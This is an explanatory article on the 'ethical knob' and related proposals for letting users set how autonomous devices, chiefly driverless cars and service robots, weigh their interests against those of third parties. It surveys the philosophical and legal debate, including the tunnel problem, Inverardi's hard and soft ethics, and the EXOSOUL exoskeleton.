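# The Ethical Knob: User Control over How Autonomous Devices Act

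## Delegating decisions to a device, and who sets its priorities

The ethical knob is a proposed control that would let the user of an autonomous device, such as a passenger in a driverless car, adjust how the device weighs the user's interests against other people's. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) coined the name in *The Ethical Knob* for an imaginary dial that would set whom a car protects in an unavoidable crash. Rival proposals would have the state decide, keep life-and-death preferences out of the car, or let the user choose within legal limits.

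Most discussions start from a case like the philosopher Jason Millar's "tunnel problem", which he described in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A driverless car is carrying a passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child tries to run across, trips, and falls in front of the entrance. Millar stipulated that the car can only hold its course and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

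### What changes when a person delegates

A human driver at the entrance to that tunnel has perhaps a second to react, and acts out of reflex and fright rather than following a policy. The car's software also responds within a fraction of a second, but it follows priorities that somebody set months or years earlier, with time to think.

That difference in timing matters morally. Many people think it is worse to kill a bystander by swerving than to let someone die by staying on course, and a driver who stays on course can use this distinction as a defence. Contissa and colleagues argue that the defence fails once someone has to choose the car's behaviour beforehand, because programming the car to stay on course is as deliberate a choice of outcome as programming it to swerve.

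Leaving the case out of the program does not obviously get around this. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, point out that the software needs decision rules for such situations even if they never arise. A car with no special rule for the tunnel would still do something there, namely whatever its ordinary rules for braking and steering produce, and the engineers who wrote those rules would have settled the matter without meaning to. (Whether it is better that nobody should mean to is one of the things in dispute.)

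The car also cannot simply hand the decision back to the passenger. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, an ethics blog post, rejects an override button because there may be no time to react. Any say the passenger has must therefore come before the emergency, and probably before the trip.

In newer systems, engineers need not write every priority down as a rule. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes a car component that learns its ethical choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgements of a system's outputs steer its training. The component learns its priorities in training, but people still settle them in advance by choosing whose judgements to collect and what to ask. The researchers also chose the two moral theories under which they trained the component: utilitarianism, which they take to require the fewest casualties,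 and Kantianism, which forbids using a person merely as a means, whatever the outcome.

A few terms need fixed meanings from here on.

- An *autonomous device* is a machine or program that selects its own actions while carrying out a task a person has given it. *Delegation* means giving a device the authority to decide and act on one's behalf.
- The *user* is the person on whose behalf the device acts. In a robotaxi that is the passenger, even though a company owns the car.
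- A *third party* is anyone the device affects who is not its user: the child in the road, a cyclist, the people in the next car.
- An *ethics setting* is a stored instruction that tells a device which values or people to favour when they conflict.
- The *default* is the setting that applies when the user has chosen nothing.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) warns that many users may rely on the default setting. To the extent that they do, whoever picks the default has decided for them.

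### Driver assistance and full automation

All of this assumes a car that drives itself. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. With a Level 2 driver-assistance system, the car may steer, brake and keep its lane, but a person must watch the road and stay ready to take over, and that person remains the driver. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to supervise or step in, although a Level 4 car drives itself only in certain places or conditions.

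In 2017, a German government ethics commission described partial automation as standard equipment in new vehicles (report hosted by the law firm Dechert). Driverless taxis were still being developed and tested then, but they have since become ordinary transport in some places. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was serving 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State regulator's data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Passengers therefore already hand over every driving decision to a device, although the tunnel case remains hypothetical.

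### The three standard accidents

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram is about to kill several people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill only one. Philosophers use the case to examine whether killing one person to save more is permissible, and whether killing is worse than letting die.

*The Ethical Decision Head* says Foot's case was "never intended to be an engineering specification", but writers on driverless cars adopted it almost at once. Bonnefon and colleagues turned it into three traffic situations for their surveys, and Contissa and colleagues based their legal analysis on the same three. Each is an *unavoidable-harm case*, a situation in which every action available to the device is expected to hurt someone.

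| Case | If the car holds its course | If the car swerves | Is the passenger at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | It kills several pedestrians | It kills one passer-by | No |
| (b) | It kills one pedestrian | It kills its own passenger | Yes |
| (c) | It kills several pedestrians | It kills its own passenger | Yes |

The cases separate considerations that usually come mixed together. In case (a), the passenger survives either way, so a setting that favours or disfavours the passenger makes no difference, leaving the old question about numbers and about killing versus letting die. Case (b), which includes the tunnel problem, sets one life against another. Counting casualties can't settle it, so a preference for the passenger or the pedestrian decides the outcome. In case (c), the numbers favour the pedestrians but self-interest favours the passenger, so a user's own choice is most likely to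 conflict with a rule of minimising deaths here.

The three cases are better read as a way to isolate a disagreement than as forecasts of what will happen in traffic. Bonnefon and colleagues grant that the cases look unlikely, but reply that with millions of driverless cars on the road, even improbable events will happen. They also concede that their scenarios contain no uncertainty about outcomes. A real car would face something more like a choice between a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and a 90 per cent chance of killing another.

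### What the car should do, and who should decide

All three cases raise the question of what the device should do, such as whether to hit the child or the wall, and the question of who should decide. Millar complained in 2014 that the press had covered the first question at length while "surprisingly little debate" had addressed the second.

The moral question of how a car should act is separate from the political question of who should decide. Someone may be certain that a car ought to minimise deaths and still think the law should leave the choice to each passenger, much as people who disapprove of eating meat may oppose a ban on it. Someone else may not know the right answer to the tunnel problem but still insist that every car give the same one. The abstract of *Never Mind the Trolley*, an article on the ethics of everyday driving, criticises trolley cases partly because they seem to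 demand a moral answer "when a political answer is called for".

The ethical knob is an answer to the second question. It does not tell a car whom to save, only whose instruction to follow.

Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups that might set a car's priorities: the consumers who buy the cars, the manufacturers who program them, and the government, which may regulate what manufacturers can offer and what consumers can choose. This list fits privately owned cars, but a robotaxi passenger buys only a ride, so the company running the fleet is a fourth candidate.

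### How the debate developed

Hölzer, writing on the regulation of self-driving cars, cites a 2023 literature review that dates the first academic publication applying ethical theory to their decisions to 2014. The dispute over user control began in the popular press the same year. In June, Millar argued that designers have no authority to impose their own answer to the tunnel problem, and that in many such cases the person in the car should choose. In August, the philosopher Patrick Lin criticized the idea of robot cars with "adjustable ethics settings" in a *Wired* article, *Here's a Terrible Idea*.

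In 2016 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller introduced the terms still used for the two sides: a *personal ethics setting*, which each user chooses, and a *mandatory ethics setting*, which law or a standard requires for every device of a kind. They defended the mandatory setting, arguing that free individual choice would leave everybody less safe. In a paper published in September 2017, Contissa and colleagues designed the personal setting as a control running from altruistic through impartial to egoistic, and examined how the law would treat a passenger who used it.

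The law was moving at about the same time. The German commission reported in 2017, and its work prepared the ground for a statute on autonomous driving in the summer of 2021, with which, as Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, puts it, Germany took the worldwide lead in regulating such cars. Between those two dates the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović presented a case against both kinds of setting at a conference in Zagreb in June 2019. The later article, Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, treats the problem as a choice among three options. A chapter entitled *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* defends a compromise, which brings the number of answers to four:

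1. *Personal setting*: each user chooses the ethics setting of the device.
2. *Mandatory setting*: the state requires one ethics setting for every device of the same kind.
3. *No life-and-death setting*: the device contains no rule for choosing one human life over another.
4. *Limited choice*: the law fixes the default and lets users depart from it only within limits.

The first two labels describe only who chooses the setting. Writers often infer from this what the setting will be. Bracanović notes that "personal" does not mean "selfish" by definition, but assumes for the sake of the argument that personal settings will mostly protect the passenger and that a mandatory one will be impartial. Both assumptions may well be right, but a passenger could choose to be sacrificed, and a government could require every car to protect its occupants first.

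### Milder choices, and other devices

Every trip requires a choice of speed, while hardly any end with a child in front of a tunnel. According to a World Economic Forum article (2018), a car moving faster than walking pace cannot avoid hitting a child who runs out at the last second, and walking pace is far too slow for people who need to get somewhere. Any speed a car chooses on a street with parked vehicles therefore trades the safety of people outside it against the time of those inside. Other choices involve similar tradeoffs with lower stakes. A shortcut through a residential street saves the passenger three minutes but adds traffic for the residents, and letting other cars merge helps their occupants but delays the passenger.

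Everyday driving differs from the crash cases partly in scale. A small preference for the passenger, repeated over thousands of trips, may do more harm than a large one that operates once in a decade. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes software that distributes risk among road users in all driving, whether or not a crash is near, and shifts some of that risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car itself. Adjustable parameters determine how much weight each ethical principle receives. The paper allows that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different emphases, but says the values should come from a consensus of all road users, so a passenger would not set them alone. Hölzer notes that the current literature still concentrates on crashes.

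Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, holds that driving automation both enhances and constrains the user's personal autonomy. For example, a blind passenger can travel alone for the first time but cannot decide whether the car waits for a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb.

Cars are the most familiar example, but Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, reviews the same kind of problem in everyday objects that have sensors, network connections and some ability to act unprompted. Loke lists the loss of user choice and control among the concerns these objects raise. The problem also arises whenever an AI agent, software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks for a user, negotiates with someone or writes to a stranger on the user's behalf.

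Who should set a device's priorities may depend on the device. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* suggests that the user of a care robot might configure its ethics, for example by asking for more or less privacy, or choose from a few presets. For driverless cars, it says the settings may be fixed, perhaps by law, but the person legally responsible for the car should at least know what they are.

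## Control over what a device does and control over personal data

Most people already have some control over their devices, and most of it concerns data. A robotaxi passenger might be able to refuse recording in the cabin, make the company delete old trips, and forbid it to sell any data to advertisers. Even if the passenger does all of this, the car still has to choose a speed on a street lined with parked vehicles, and it does exactly what it would have done before at the entrance to the tunnel.

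A *privacy setting* governs what a device, or the company behind it, may collect, keep and share about a person. A *behaviour setting*, of which an ethics setting is one kind, governs what the device does on that person's behalf. Loke writes that security and data privacy are central to whether connected objects behave ethically, but that concerns about their behaviour go beyond both.

| | Privacy setting | Behaviour setting |
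|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Information about the user | Actions the device takes for the user |
| Who bears the consequences | Mostly the user | The user, third parties, or both |
| When it takes effect | When the device collects or passes on data, and for as long as anyone holds them | When the device acts, perhaps months after the user chose |
| Whether anyone can undo the result | Partly: a company can delete its own records, but not copies that have spread | It depends on the act: a lost parking space matters little, and a death is final |
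| What the user's consent can settle | Most of the matter, since the user is the person exposed | Only the risks that fall on the user |

The row on consent matters most. Someone who agrees to share location data accepts a risk to themselves, which is a good reason to let the company have the data. A passenger who agrees to be sacrificed in the tunnel also accepts a loss of their own. But if the passenger agrees that the car should protect its passenger first, the risk falls on the child, who has not consented to it. Anyone who defends a self-protective setting therefore needs a justification other than the user's consent.

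Control over what a device does and control over personal data sometimes differ only in degree. People who upload their address book expose their friends, and the cameras on a driverless car film everyone on the pavement. Some behaviour settings, such as how often a care robot reminds its owner to take a pill, affect hardly anyone but the user. Consent covers only the person who gives it, but behaviour settings more often affect people who haven't consented, and with more at stake.

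### Inverardi's argument

In *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Paola Inverardi argues that autonomous machines "tend to occupy the free space in a democratic society" where people used to make the many decisions that the law leaves to their own morality. An engineer now makes those decisions in advance, and the user can only accept or refuse the service. Inverardi considers this loss less visible and more serious than the loss of privacy, and argues that the debate about privacy has missed it.

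She complains that accept-or-refuse choices leave no room for a person's own moral views. Someone who wants a service but objects to one thing it does cannot express that objection. She finds the same problem even where European law requires websites to ask for consent to cookies, because the consent screens demand so much time and expertise that users are often left with only accepting or not accepting. She also finds codes of ethics for developers inadequate, because they leave producers with both the power and the burden of protecting users.

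Inverardi argues from human dignity that people must be able to control both the information about themselves and the decisions that autonomous systems make on their behalf. She takes the idea of dignity from a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, and understands it as the recognition that people deserve respect in their dealings with autonomous technologies.

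The second half of that demand is a more general form of the ethical knob. The inference from dignity to user control is hasty, though, because the pedestrian has dignity too, and a person might invoke it to argue that a stranger's preferences shouldn't determine how the car acts.

Inverardi's simplest example is a first-in, first-out queue managed by software. A person in the queue wants to give their place to an older woman further back. At an ordinary counter the two would just swap places, but the software has no function for this. Inverardi uses the example, which she expects readers to find trivial, to argue that digital systems have made procedures more rigid than the law ever required. People keep hearing "yes this could be possible, but the system does not allow it". She adds that the system may already have linked each place to a named person and sent all the personal information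 to the service provider, which would make an exchange technically easy.

In the queue, control over what the device does is separate from control over personal data. Perfect privacy would not help anyone give up their place, and the system's full knowledge of everyone in line has not helped either.

It is also an easy case, because swapping places delays nobody else, provided the two people take about as long at the counter. If the user could instead let the woman in and stay just behind her, everybody who had been between them would wait longer without having agreed to it. A designer who adds a button for generosity has to decide whether it swaps the two places or lets the other person in ahead of the user.

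### Hard and soft ethics

If some decisions belong to the system and others to the user, there must be a border between them. Inverardi draws it using two terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018).

Floridi uses *hard ethics* to mean the moral reasoning that goes into making, shaping or changing the law. It can require people to do something the law forbids. He calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the woman who broke the law by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. *Soft ethics* concerns what people ought to do beyond existing regulation, without going against it or trying to change it. Floridi pictures the space of soft ethics as a trapezoid with technical feasibility as its base, legal compliance and human rights as its sides, and an open top. He thinks soft ethics works best where the law is already decent,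 and he admits that the two kinds of ethics are usually intertwined in practice.

Under Inverardi's division of labour, the producer guarantees that the device complies with hard ethics, and the user's soft ethics should shape whatever the law leaves open. If the user has expressed no preference, the device follows hard ethics and the producer's default soft ethics, such as first in, first out.

Inverardi goes further than Floridi. Floridi lists individuals, companies and governments among those who can exercise soft ethics, but he is concerned with what they ought to do. Inverardi includes a person's moral preferences in soft ethics and gives that person authority over them. A lawful preference can still be bad, such as a user's preference that their car give way only to expensive cars. Floridi's soft ethics would provide grounds for criticising that user, but in Inverardi's scheme the preference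 seems to fall within the user's authority.

Later work has changed the meanings of hard and soft ethics further. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023) uses soft ethics to mean "individual preferences, aspirations, and desires" and hard ethics to mean compliance with laws and accepted ways of behaving. These definitions leave no place for breaking an unjust law on moral grounds, as Rosa Parks did. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) limits hard ethics to non-negotiable constraints, such as safety and certification. It treats autonomy, privacy and fairness as soft values that allow controlled trade-offs, although European law protects privacy as a right.

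Such shifts can change who controls a decision. Inverardi treats first come, first served as a producer's default, so a user may depart from it. Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) class the same rule as hard ethics in *RobEthiChor*, a system that lets robots act on their users' moral preferences, though they cite no law that imposes it on people waiting for a lift. The label makes little difference in their design, because the rule applies only when the users' preferences produce no agreement. But a company that relabelled its other defaults as hard ethics could prevent users from changing them at all.

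Inverardi gives individuals only the decisions that break no law and violate no fundamental right. In the tunnel case, this distinction does not settle whether the choice belongs to the user if no statute prescribes the outcome. The child's right to life might take the choice away from the user, but the passenger has the same right.

### Two cars and one parking space

Inverardi's longer example is set in a shopping mall car park. Two rented driverless cars, A and B, each with one passenger, are competing for the same free space. The producers set both cars to a default that she calls utilitarian. Each car looks for the free space nearest the destination, and if two cars compete for a space, the closer one gets it. Car A is closer.

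The passenger in car B is in weak health and has chosen to disclose this. The passenger in car A is inclined to be generous to people in weak health. When the cars exchange messages, A receives this information and leaves the space to B.

Here the two kinds of control depend on each other. If B's passenger keeps the illness private, the generosity of A's passenger has no effect and the default applies, and if A has no behaviour setting, B's passenger discloses a medical fact and gets nothing for it. Inverardi describes B's passenger as having a "tradeoff" attitude to privacy, disclosing the illness because people nearby might respond generously. She notes that drivers already do something similar when they display signs for a baby or a disabled person on board.

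However, the sick passenger takes the greater risk, having to disclose an illness first without knowing whether anyone generous is nearby. The generous passenger risks only a longer walk. An electronic message about someone's health could also spread further than a sign in a rear window, because other machines could store and forward it. Nothing in the example stops a healthy passenger from claiming to be ill.

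Inverardi asks, without answering, how a passenger would load personal preferences into a rented car that carries somebody else an hour later, and how that passenger would inform surrounding vehicles.

In both of her examples the user gives something up, which makes user control look more attractive than it might otherwise. The mechanism that lets A's passenger yield to the sick would also let another passenger tell the car never to yield to anyone. That instruction would be just as lawful, and it would leave B's passenger worse off.

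### The software exoskeleton

Inverardi belongs to a group that has proposed a way to give users this kind of control. In *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy*, Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues (2019) object that digital systems increasingly make decisions on people's behalf without consulting them. They propose a personal layer of software between a person and the systems around them that applies that person's preferences in each interaction. The work is part of EXOSOUL, a project of the University of L'Aquila in Italy.

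The project's plan has one component for each kind of control.

- *Active data* serve privacy. The software would wrap each piece of personal data in code that governs its use, sharing and destruction according to the owner's wishes. The data could even destroy themselves, by analogy with the programmed death of a biological cell.
- An *ethical actuator* serves behaviour. It would intercept commands on their way from the part of a device that decides to the part that moves, and block those that the user's preferences rule out.

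The plan cites the ethical knob and treats the trolley problem as an extreme case among more ordinary ones. The exoskeleton might be anything from a code library on a phone to a chip in the body.

An actuator that works by blocking actions is suited to cases where doing nothing is safe. It would work in the car park, where A only has to refrain from turning in. In the tunnel, blocking the swerve means hitting the child, so the software would have to choose between two harms rather than just block one.

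The exoskeleton also depends on manufacturers letting outside software into their machines. EXOSOUL proposes to address this by having its users deal only with the part of the digital world that accepts their requirements. The pressure this puts on manufacturers would depend on how many users there are and whether any manufacturer offers them an alternative.

### Turning answers into dispositions

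An exoskeleton needs information about what its owner would want. The project first tried established personality questionnaires, which sorted people by traits such as idealism and Machiavellianism. Alfieri and colleagues report that the results were poor predictors, and conclude that such labels are neither necessary nor sufficient to work out how someone would act in a particular situation.

Their replacement questionnaire presents thirteen everyday scenarios. In one, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down, a messy line forms, and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand. The respondent, who is about to leave, answers yes or no to whether they would stop and help. They then rate from 1 to 5 how much each of these factors influenced their choice: consequences for others, consequences for themselves, personal experience, and respect for the law.

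Of 122 participants, 88 completed this questionnaire, taking 26 minutes on average. In a scenario about taking ripe fruit from a private park, 86 per cent said they would not. They gave respect for the law an average weight of 4.04, only slightly above the 4.01 they gave personal experience. Personal experience scored high almost everywhere, and Alfieri and colleagues concede that this makes it uninformative. Their pilot checked whether the questions worked as intended, but did not compare participants' answers with their later behaviour.

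*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format for the answers. A *disposition* is a property that shows itself under the right conditions, as a glass's fragility does when someone drops it. It pairs a stimulus S with a manifestation M, and can be roughly stated as "if this person were in S, they would do M". Dispositions also come in degrees. The generosity in the car park has this form, with a sick rival as the stimulus and leaving the space as the manifestation, unlike a standing order to give way to everyone.

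Donati and colleagues group scenarios by which of the four considerations are at stake, so that they can cover situations the questionnaire never mentioned. Each consideration is either at stake or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 categories, and a preference found in one scenario is meant to hold for all others in its category. Willingness to help the post-office clerk would thus count as evidence about every situation in which only the consequences for others are at stake, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one answer.

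Before recording a disposition, the software must also check that the answer fits the reason given for it. If someone would help the clerk and rates consequences for others 4, the answer passes. If they would help but rate consequences for others 1, it fails and the software records nothing. The paper assumes that a function, which it calls an oracle, can make this judgement, and leaves building it to future work, which may be difficult. Someone who once worked behind such a counter might help for that reason, rating personal experience 5 and consequences for others 1, and the check as described would discard this coherent answer.

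### What researchers have built so far

*Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022) used generic questions to sort people into privacy profiles, then recommended settings to them. A test on a fitness dataset suggested that generic questions were enough.

In 2025, Memon and colleagues gave users control over behaviour by putting their dispositions into working robots. Each user grades how readily they would give way to different kinds of people, and the grades can vary by place. One invented user, Alice, gives injured people a 2 at the airport and a 4 in a hospital. The researchers tested 45 pairings of invented users, with robots negotiating on their behalf over a shared resource. The robots reached agreement in 77.8 per cent of 180 runs in the airport setting and 73.3 per cent of 180 in the hospital, in about 0.7 seconds on average. In the remaining runs,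 neither user's profile favoured giving way.

Every outcome matched what the researchers had predicted from the profiles, so the software applies a profile faithfully. Because the users were invented, the results cannot show whether a profile accurately describes a real person, a question the paper places outside its scope. A doctoral thesis by Memon (2025) proposes a tool that would generate profile questionnaires automatically.

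*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to a single robot that serves several people at once. In simulation, the system responded within 1.5 seconds.

These systems fall well short of the exoskeleton proposed in 2019. RobEthiChor works only with machines that adopt its architecture, whereas the exoskeleton would go with its owner from one maker's device to another's. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) says that EXOSOUL had been running for over ten years, and still describes the exoskeleton as something the project aims to build.

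### Moral profiles as personal data

The distinction between the two kinds of setting is somewhat less clear in the robots of 2025 and 2026. Reichert and colleagues let users withhold personal details such as an illness or a disability. The robot then leaves those details out of its decision, which may change the service the user receives. For example, a person who hides a disability waits as long as someone without one. This is formally a privacy choice, but it also changes what the robot does and can disadvantage users who keep information private.

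Control over what a device does can also weaken control over personal data, because a record of how someone wants a device to behave reveals information about that person. The profiles in RobEthiChor grade a person's readiness to give way to various groups, including pregnant people, non-native speakers and people with infectious symptoms. The method of Donati and colleagues would attribute a "law defying" disposition to a respondent who would take the fruit and cares little that this is illegal. Hard ethics would stop a device from acting on that disposition, but it would remain on file and might interest an employer or an insurer.

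Memon and colleagues recognise the problem and treat moral preferences as sensitive information. In their design, the robots send each other only facts about their users' present condition, never their profiles. They share these facts one at a time, disclose only what the user has agreed to, and delete what they received when the negotiation ends. The paper does not cover full security for real deployments but points to cryptographic methods that might provide it.

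Even so, a device's behaviour can reveal its user's ethical preferences, and encryption cannot prevent this. In their worked example, Alice's robot refuses to let Bob go first when it learns that he is elderly, but gives way when it learns that his flight is also about to leave. Anyone who followed the exchange would have a fair idea of how Alice ranks old age against urgency. Similarly, if a car never lets anyone merge, its owner's neighbours could guess its setting after a few weeks.

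Loss of privacy can change the ethical settings users choose, as well as reveal them. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) connects loss of privacy with loss of autonomy on the grounds that privacy protects the formation of a person's own beliefs and desires. Users who expect others to read their moral profile may fill it in to suit those readers, and the device would then act on preferences the users do not hold.

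### What data-protection law gives the user

A search for a legal right to a behaviour setting would naturally start with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Much of the regulation concerns personal data itself, including clear requests for consent, erasure, and the right to receive a copy of one's own data, but it also contains a rule about automated decisions. *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*, a 2018 overview, mentions official guidance on such decisions and says that the interpretation of the law in this area still needed to be developed further.

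Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is a bank's automatic refusal of a loan. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that another law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result, and demand that a human step in.

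The article fits autonomous devices badly. It protects people who are the subject of a machine's decision, but a device usually makes decisions on its user's behalf. In the tunnel case, the child resembles the loan applicant more than the passenger does, but a right to contest the decision afterwards is of no use to the child. More importantly, the article gives people a way to avoid or challenge certain decisions, but nothing in its wording entitles a user to choose the criteria, whether for how a car divides risk or for a queue that forbids exchanges.

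The regulation gives more protection to the moral profile. A profile linked to an identifiable person is personal data, and Article 9 puts special restrictions on data that reveal, among other things, someone's health or their religious or philosophical beliefs. The illness disclosed in the car park is clearly health data. It is harder to say whether a table of grades for giving way to the elderly reveals a philosophical belief, though a detailed enough profile probably would.

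*The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, an article on training medical AI without pooling patients' records, observes that European data-protection law centres on individual privacy and whether people can be identified. The law therefore misses harms that arise while the data stay anonymous, for instance when a system trained on them calculates insurance premiums. Similarly, a driverless car that kept no information about anybody could still follow a rule that shifts risk from its passenger to the pedestrians it passes, and data-protection law would give those pedestrians few grounds to object.

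## The case for user choice and the ethical knob

Data-protection law gives people little say over how a device acts on their behalf, so the case for giving them more has to rest on moral argument. Jason Millar made such an argument before anyone designed an ethical knob, starting with the example of a heart patient rather than a car.

### Devices as moral proxies

In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) describes Jane, an invented patient whose story he based on first-hand accounts. After Jane has a heart attack, surgeons implant a defibrillator, which monitors her heartbeat and delivers shocks when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Three uneventful years later, she is in a meeting at work when she feels something like a horse's kick in the chest, and then several more. Her doctors tell her the device has saved her life.

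The defibrillator also settles whether anyone should try to revive Jane at all, a question people answer differently. Leaving it on carries out a decision to try, and switching it off carries out a decision not to. Jane can't switch it off herself, so if she stopped wanting to be revived, it would still carry out someone else's decision.

Millar calls such a device a *moral proxy*. In medicine, a moral proxy is a person who makes healthcare decisions for a patient who cannot make them. Courts in Canada and the United States expect the proxy to choose what the patient would have chosen, so an ideal proxy only passes on the patient's wishes. Relatives often find this hard. In a British Columbia case, parents refused a routine operation for their severely disabled seven-year-old son because they thought it would only prolong his suffering, and the central question was whether they could separate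 his interests from their own. Millar suggests that a well-designed machine might come closer to the ideal, since bias and emotion would not interfere. In his view, the machine does not have to understand anything, and engineers only have to treat it as if it were a proxy and ask whose decision it is carrying out.

His rule for answering that question comes from the history of medicine. Until late in the twentieth century, doctors commonly made intimate decisions for their patients and lied to them as a matter of principle. Medical ethics now condemns this as *paternalism* and requires *informed consent*: the doctor may think one treatment is clearly best, but has to explain the options and let the patient choose. Millar lists four conditions for such consent. The patient must be able to understand what the choice involves, be free from pressure, have a reasonably full set of options, and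 be able to change their mind later.

Millar then puts a man called Steve in the car approaching the tunnel. If Google has programmed the car to always protect its passenger when the car is not legally at fault, the car is Google's proxy. It will kill the child even if Steve believes he ought to risk his own life for a child. Millar thinks Steve should decide, because the life at risk is his and not the manufacturer's. He adds that keeping Steve out of the decision is paternalistic even if the car does what Steve would have wanted. A doctor who gives a patient the right treatment without asking wrongs the patient in the same way.

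That last step makes the argument stronger than a plea to give customers what they like, because it concerns who has the authority to decide. The argument holds even if users are not wise or generous, and even if companies are good at guessing what users want, since guessing well does not give a company that authority.

Millar argues that designers have an ethical obligation to give a defibrillator a switch that the patient can control. He is suspicious of unexplained defaults, because users have not consented to settings they don't know about. He therefore wants engineers to make users activate some modes explicitly. He accepts that devices need protection against accidental changes, but objects to placing an expert between a competent patient and the switch. Engineers who never consider these issues may practise what he calls accidental paternalism. His longer work, *Technological Moral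 Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making In Robotics*, uses the comparison with medicine to borrow established norms from bioethics.

Millar sets limits on user choice. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post on the tunnel case, he supports user choice because he thinks the case has no right answer, but he thinks it would be absurd to let someone pick a program that swerves only to avoid males. The post asks why people's moral convictions should count only within a certain range, and suggests a different justification. Perhaps there is a right answer, and we know roughly where it lies (which rules out the sexist program) but not exactly what it is. Letting individuals choose within that range would then be a sensible response to ignorance. This defence is more modest than Millar's but also more fragile, since it would no longer hold if anybody found the answer.

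### What should survive when something fails

In 2020 Sadjad Soltanzadeh, Jai Galliott and Natalia Jevglevskaja approached user choice through the way engineers deal with failure. Engineers try to prevent failures with sturdy parts and good sensors. They also plan for the failures they can't prevent, so that a system keeps its most important features when part of it breaks down. This ability is called *resilience*, and designing for it requires somebody to decide which features matter most. Writing during the Australian bushfires, the three point out that making a region more resilient to fire means first deciding whether to prioritize people, wildlife, power plants or something else.

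They treat a road network in the same way. If a car can only fall from a bridge, run over cyclists or hit pedestrians, it is too late to prevent harm, and the remaining question is which values the network will protect. An ethics setting lets people decide in advance rather than leave the decision to learned driving software whose choices may look random.

A mandatory setting would do this as well as a personal one. They favor the personal setting because it respects the user's autonomy, meaning a person's authority over decisions that matter to their own life. The network preserves this important value however the user adjusts the setting, even when a crash hurts someone. They would also have regulators forbid some settings, such as any that discriminate by race or gender, and they compare this restriction to compulsory seat belts.

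Many of their examples are mild, such as telling the car to take the route with the lowest emissions, stop for an animal, or slow down and let others merge. A user might change these instructions from one trip to the next. They also extend the idea to autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict can allow an attack likely to kill an enemy fighter even where a less harmful attack would work equally well at no extra risk. A commander could set the weapon to use the less harmful means even where the law doesn't require it.

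The argument works well for emissions and merging but less well for crashes. If autonomy is authority over decisions that matter to one's own life, the pedestrian has it too, and a passenger who sets the car to protect its passenger first has made a life-or-death decision for the pedestrian. The network then preserves the passenger's autonomy by overriding the pedestrian's. It is also odd to say the network keeps its core values when one car protects its passenger and the next protects the pedestrian, since the only constant across crashes is that users are allowed to choose.

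### The three settings

In Contissa and colleagues' proposal, the passenger chooses a moral approach, and the car estimates the risks and carries out the choice. The manufacturer offers the settings and makes sure the car follows them.

The argument for the knob is practical as well as moral. If the law made every car impartial, many people might refuse to use them, even if they were much safer than human drivers. If manufacturers chose the settings, competition for buyers would push them towards cars that protect their passengers. A knob avoids both problems, though most users might still turn it to the selfish end.

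The simplest version of the knob has three positions.

- In *altruistic* mode, other people's lives outweigh the passengers', and the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others.
- In *impartial* mode, every life counts equally, and the car minimises the number of deaths.
- In *egoistic* mode, the passengers' lives outweigh everybody else's, and the car always protects its passengers.

In the three standard accidents, the positions have these results.

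| Setting | (a) Several pedestrians or one passer-by | (b) One pedestrian or the passenger | (c) Several pedestrians or the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Swerves and kills the passer-by | Swerves and kills the passenger | Swerves and kills the passenger |
| Impartial | Swerves and kills the passer-by | A tie, which a preset rule or chance decides | Swerves and kills the passenger |
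| Egoistic | Swerves and kills the passer-by | Holds its course and kills the pedestrian | Holds its course and kills the pedestrians |

In case (a), no passenger is at risk, so Contissa and colleagues have the car save the larger number in every mode. This fits Millar's reasoning that Steve should decide because Steve's own life is at risk.

In case (b), an impartial car needs a tie-breaking rule because one person dies either way. Contissa and colleagues mention a presumption for the passenger, a presumption for the third party, or a random choice. The manufacturer would presumably pick one. Even if a passenger chose impartiality after a good deal of thought, the car would follow the manufacturer's rule when choosing between the passenger and the child in Millar's tunnel case.

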